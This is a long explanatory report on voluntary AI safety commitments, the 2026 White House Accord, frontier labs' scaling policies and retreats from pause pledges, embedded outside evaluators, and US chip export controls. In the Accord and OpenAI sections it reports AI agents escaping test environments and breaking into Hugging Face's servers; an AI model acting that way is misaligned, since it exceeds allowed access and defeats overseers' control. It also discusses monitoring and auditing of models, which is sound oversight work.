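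The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. However, the individual scores listed in the same paper for the September group average 42.9%. They would average 44.6% if Adobe had scored 50% instead of the listed 36.7%, so either the reported average or Adobe's score is probably left over from an earlier draft. The gap between early and late signers is about 24 points if the reported average is right, or 26 if the listed scores are.

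The early signers may have scored higher for reasons other than signing early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better, and they doubt that extra time explains much, because both groups had more than 15 months. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading labs, and those six had the highest scores. Inflection, the seventh, scored 36.7%, about the same as the weaker companies in the later group. One company is weak evidence, but the gap seems to be more between large frontier developers and everyone else than between early and late signers.

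### What the scores measure

A company with a low score may still have acted on its promises, because only the sixth, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have had excellent security for its model weights without disclosing it, perhaps because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm.

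A high score does not show that a company's models were safe. The promise on watermarks had the best average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies earned a point for having a forum to share information because they had joined a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models directly.

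The scoring also barely measures how well companies carried out their commitments. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks labs' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that paid bounties to people who reported flaws, but not for jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, which the first commitment explicitly mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a possible precursor. OpenAI had the highest score, but its whistleblower described a single week of testing for GPT-4o.

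Even complete information about what companies did would not show how much the promises changed their behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but they might have done so anyway because it is good marketing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want future commitments to define fulfilment precisely and to differ for companies that train models and companies that mostly use them.

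### After the change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' 2023 commitments. The companies had made them to the public as well as to the White House, and had said they would last until regulation replaced them. No federal law has replaced them, so by their own terms they are still in force.

Much of the pressure on companies to keep their commitments disappeared. Biden's White House had said that it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), from Trump's White House, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces, stayed in place, but companies had less reason to fear enforcement. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a review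 of the commission's earlier investigations to make sure that they did not rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Some of what the companies promised in 2023 moved into state law instead. The reporting duties in California's SB 53 overlap with those promises, though lawmakers may not have taken the idea from them. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at the differences between state AI laws, which he regards as a costly burden on the industry.

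Trump returned to voluntary measures after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. His order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days and the companies had wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

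### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI) signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. The Accord calls for each company to set up four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine lists.

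1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

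The idea apparently came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, one of the signatories. He began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted the text, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The signatories and the administration described the Accord differently. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) says in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks treated the matter as finished. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, and The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)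 quotes him as saying that nobody meant it to be the only thing the companies would do. The Accord itself, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, is bolder. It calls the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which is close to claiming that they are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

Five of the six companies had already signed the 2023 commitments, so the two texts show what changed in three years.

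| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 6 companies |
| When testing or monitoring applies | Major public releases of new models | Training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Red-teaming by outside experts, rewards for reporting flaws | An auditor or evaluator who assesses the company's controls |
| Role of the board | None | An independent committee oversees the process |
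| Publication | A safety report for each significant new model | No duty to publish |
| Protecting model weights | A separate promise | Not one of the four layers |
| Watermarks, bias and privacy | Separate promises | Not among the four layers |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Lawmakers may want to codify it "over time" |

### For and against the Accord

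The Accord addresses recent failures better than the older promises do. In 2023, the companies promised to red-team models before public release, but the incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Controls that apply throughout training and deployment could catch such problems earlier. The outside auditor is also an advance. Red-teamers look for faults in a model, while an auditor can ask whether the company would notice a fault and act on it. A board committee that has received a written warning would also find it hard to claim ignorance later.

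Supporters of the accord can also point out that it is already in place, while a federal law is not. xAI, which had not signed in 2023, signed this time. So did both Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development, and executives who do not. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports his view alongside several critical ones.

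Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubts that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing when the companies' interests may differ from the public's. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NEPM also points out that the companies were already meeting some of the Accord's commitments, or had made them before. Compliance with those commitments will therefore show little about the Accord's effect.

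A more specific weakness is that the Accord's auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what is intended. If a lab sets a lenient standard and meets it, the auditor can truthfully report that everything works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Good standards could largely fix this, but until they exist, two companies could pass audits that have almost nothing in common.

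Secrecy is harder to fix, because the Accord sends the auditor's findings only to the board. It is weaker here than the 2023 commitments, which at least promised public reports. Researchers repeating Wang and colleagues' study might be able to count auditors and committees, but would not learn what they had found. Unenforced promises depend largely on the chance that violations will be exposed, and under the Accord that would require leaks, reporting duties under other laws, or harm too visible to hide.

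The threat of legislation gives companies a reason to make self-regulation work, but Trump also weakened that threat. The Accord leaves open the possibility of future laws, but on the day of the signing he promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails".

Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir all signed voluntary commitments in 2023, but none of them signed the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

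### What the signatories have done since

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

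The companies agreed only to "aim" for the board committee to meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the arrangement remains voluntary.

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they only cover setting up the system, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any model.

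## Company policies that promised to stop at a danger line

The White House Accord commits companies to monitor their models, but not to stop if they find a dangerous one. Several signatories had already promised to stop in their own frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic was the first to make this promise, and the changes to its policy show how the promise held up as models grew more capable.

### Capability, test, safeguard

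Under these frameworks, a company names a dangerous capability, such as seriously helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the company must put stated safeguards in place before releasing it, and in some cases before training a stronger one.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same rule, because it restricts little until a test comes out positive. The tests have to give enough warning, though. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that barely passed would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Since four is less than six, the next test would come before a model reached the danger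 line.

The weakness of the design is that one company draws the line, runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can rewrite the policy.

### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

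OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, which covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. OpenAI would rate each risk from low to critical. It would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with early-warning tests for what it calls critical capability levels.

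Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Longterm Wiki, each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded them. This went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which did not oblige companies to withhold a model. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

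There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At the previous summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute that access.

The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published shortly before the summit or as it opened, while xAI produced only a draft. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed the deadline, and in July 2026 reviewers were still urging both to publish a full framework.

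### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first major revision, in October 2024, kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it loosened the testing rules. It extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate future progress.

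Anthropic also listed the ways it had broken the letter of the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had added more than minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but without the buffer nobody could be sure that a test would give warning in time. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because its methods could not support confident predictions of that kind.

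In March 2025, Anthropic gave up another promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 became that model in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the detailed warning signs did not exist. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

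Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than by stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the company lowered the standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, when it released the third version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would no longer abide by the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safety standards are now among the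 recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August builds its argument about misaligned models from eight main claims, one of which is only that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report explains much more of the company's reasoning than a list of safety levels would, but no single test result would oblige Anthropic to stop.

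### If a rival moves first

Companies had begun to make exceptions for competition well before 2026. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing ahead recklessly. By October 2024, a footnote in the policy let it lower its required safeguards if any rival passed a danger line without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

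OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's less demanding clause, whether the company adopts its framework's measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

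Anthropic's current policy instead lists the situations in which it would have to delay. These involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

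Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

Its justification is that if one careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two careless rivals have a 3% chance each, and these risks are independent. The total risk is about 6.9%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5.9%. But if its absence raises each rival's risk to 3.5%, the total returns to about 6.9%.

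These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how much one lab's presence restrains or helps the others. Anthropic offers no estimate of that. It also gave up the promise because of a forecast, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

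### Where the policies changed conduct

The if-then design worked most clearly with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling indicated that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID" with such help. The policy called for ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic released the model with filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights. Anthropic still promises to keep these protections or stronger ones, whatever its competitors do.

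Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, but that decision is weaker evidence for this kind of policy. Hacking ability is not one of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, so the company evidently held back a valuable model without a rule requiring it to.

Public goals may also speed up safety work. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal system that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met the goal in October, almost three months early.

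The hardest test of the policy came in November 2026, over the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet the threshold.

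Measuring this is difficult. Anthropic reworded the definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases in which AI tools helped greatly but overall progress was not accelerating. Its February report had rated the risk from automated research very low, but METR (2026), the evaluator, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

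Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR separately estimated the speed-up at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic is far from the line at the low end of that range and well past it at the high end, and METR's evaluators could not determine which was the case, even with unusual access.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic did not think that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself, but it called that assessment uncertain.

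Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and barred the company from training or releasing such a model without the required safeguards. Less than nine months after dropping the promise to stop at that line, Anthropic announced that it had reached it. Crossing the threshold still has consequences under the current policy. For example, if a Risk Report on such a model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must assess the full version. But the policy requires a delay only if one of its conditions about competitors applies.

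### The Safety Index

The broadest comparison of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers found that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and called this a "moving goalpost". They also questioned who could stop a release, since OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group and it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment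 independently of its executives. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

The Future of Life Institute, which issued the grades, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, so poor grades for self-regulation support its case. At least two of the seven reviewers also run advocacy groups. Reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinion. The finding about pause pledges is stronger, because in Anthropic's case anyone can check it against the text of the policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

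### Evaluators inside the labs

A company that evaluates its own models may not notice when one crosses its danger line, or may notice and not disclose it. Outside evaluators could help, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these evaluators often have limited access to models, little information and little time. In February 2026, METR began testing closer outside evaluation with a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

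In a September essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing outside evaluators into the company. By mid-October, six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its inspectors and can end the arrangement.

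An outside evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as its access. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

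METR's November study of research speed, carried out under a separate agreement, shows how much redactions can limit outside scrutiny. The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He may be right, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of examining the evidence.

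### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also promised to embed outside assessors, but around the start of October it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

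OpenAI says the three safety researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published.

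The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had given her and failed to remove when she asked.

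The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI's investigators suspected that someone had leaked information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who was helping METR. They found that some of the three dismissed researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an app that OpenAI had not approved for this. The company says this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to the press, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt.

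Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published its evidence. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make its staff less willing to talk to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, so it did not end outside scrutiny. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

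The three had been warning about new model designs that would leave less of a model's reasoning in writing, where people can monitor it. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes information about model architecture, so the embedded evaluators may also struggle to see such a change coming.

### Competition and the law

The main evidence that these policies fail under competition is what happened to the pause pledges. Four leading companies weakened theirs while the models were becoming more dangerous, which is when the pledges were supposed to matter. The less demanding parts of the policies lasted better. Anthropic kept its filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons, and it now publishes more about its risks than it did in 2023. Competition seems to have weakened the promises in proportion to how much they would hold a company back.

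Defenders reply that the frameworks were a useful model for legislation. GovAI credits them with laying a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

So far, lawmakers have done much more to require companies to publish a framework than to require them to stop. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and did not prevent it from doing so. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can be revised again.

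## Chip export controls as a way to slow rivals and buy time

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it feared that less careful competitors would set the pace of AI development. Export controls are meant to slow one group of competitors, Chinese AI companies, by limiting the chips they can buy. The controls are law, so they don't depend on any company's goodwill.

Supporters claim that chip export controls preserve an American lead in AI, and that this lead makes AI safer because whoever is ahead can slow down and be careful. People often treat these as one claim, but the controls could fully preserve the lead without making anyone safer if the leaders used it only to get further ahead.

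### Who made each claim

The US government has defended the controls as a way to stay ahead. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, writes that American officials concluded in 2022 that having the leading AI companies and the most data centres would increase US power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) describes the goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. It treats computing power as the only basis of the American edge, because it judges China equal or superior in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. The Center for a New American Security's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls strong controls "the surest path to ensuring the United States leads the global AI transition".

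The argument that export controls buy time for caution comes from people worried about AI itself, above all Amodei, who argued in April 2025 that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to develop AI more slowly. The government has not adopted this argument. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, cited national security and American leadership when it tightened them in November 2026, and did not mention slower development (BIS, 2026).

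### How the controls work

The controls apply to finished chips, chipmaking machines and a special kind of memory. A company needs a licence from the bureau to export any of these to China, and the bureau can refuse or attach conditions. The rules also cover many products made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

To decide which chips need a licence, regulators use a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the multiplication makes the scores comparable. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

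990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The main limit is 4,800, slightly below the score of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

Regulators also check performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could split a powerful design into four small chips, each below the limit, and sell them as a set.

The most important machines are extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and China has not been able to buy them. Epoch AI finds that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses. It expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

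The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. HBM consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so a shortage of HBM limits how many good AI chips a company can make, however many processors it has.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology in 2019. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to every company in China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that kept most of the processing power but had slower connections, and sold them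 legally in China for about a year.

In October 2023, regulators replaced the test for connection speed with the one for density. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,370 but plenty of fast memory, so it was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the H20 brought Nvidia $12–15 billion in 2024. Each new limit gave Nvidia a target to design for, and the company had a strong commercial incentive to get as close to it as possible.

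The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. It let close allies buy freely, essentially banned sales to countries of concern, and set quantity limits and licensing requirements for everyone else. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

By then the administration had also tightened controls on the H20. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. *Nvidia will stop including China in its forecasts* (Stewart and Eadicicco, 2025) reports that the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock. In July the administration reversed its decision. The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump shortly before, though Huang doubted that he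 had changed the president's mind. The Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. A January 2026 rule then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. It required testing in the United States before export, screening of customers and a promise that American buyers would not have to wait longer for chips. It also capped sales of each chip to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

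The government charges a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for testing. CNAS suggests that this may avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports. CNAS also calculated that if Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to American customers, the limit would allow China to buy half of those 1.7 million, or 850,000. Including a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, the total would be equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s.

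### China and the H200

Beijing did not want most of these chips. Chinese customs officers told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Brookings reports that none had bought any by mid-May.

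Brookings gives several reasons for the refusal. Beijing wanted a market for its own chipmakers and had learned from the H20 affair that Washington could withdraw permission at any time. The American tax arrangement may have made matters worse, because Chinese officials reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the chips on their way through the United States. When Beijing rejected the H20, CFR thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then offered much better ones and Beijing still held back, which counts against that theory.

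Some H200s eventually reached China. In July, the head of the bureau told Congress that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Beijing allowed the first limited deliveries to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside mainland China.

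Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it told investors that it had since stopped shipping them, but did not say why or for how long. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 were probably not part of that quarter's sales.

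By December, the Commerce Department had approved sales of about 880,000 chips, according to congressional records described in Times Leader's *Chinese access to American chip tech under microscope*. That is almost exactly the maximum CNAS had calculated. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Beijing therefore did more than Washington in 2026 to keep H200s out of mainland China.

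### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its production is a reasonable guide to how well China can replace American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In processing power, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The share could be as high as 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

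A year earlier, CFR used a different method and also forecast a very small share: under 3% in its median case, and about 4% for 2026 even if Huawei made twice as many chips as that case assumed. Both estimates leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers and compare chips by their specifications. Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because their software is less mature. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieved 60% of an H100's performance.

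Epoch AI identifies memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. About 500,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 probably use a slower, more plentiful type of memory. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China made, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

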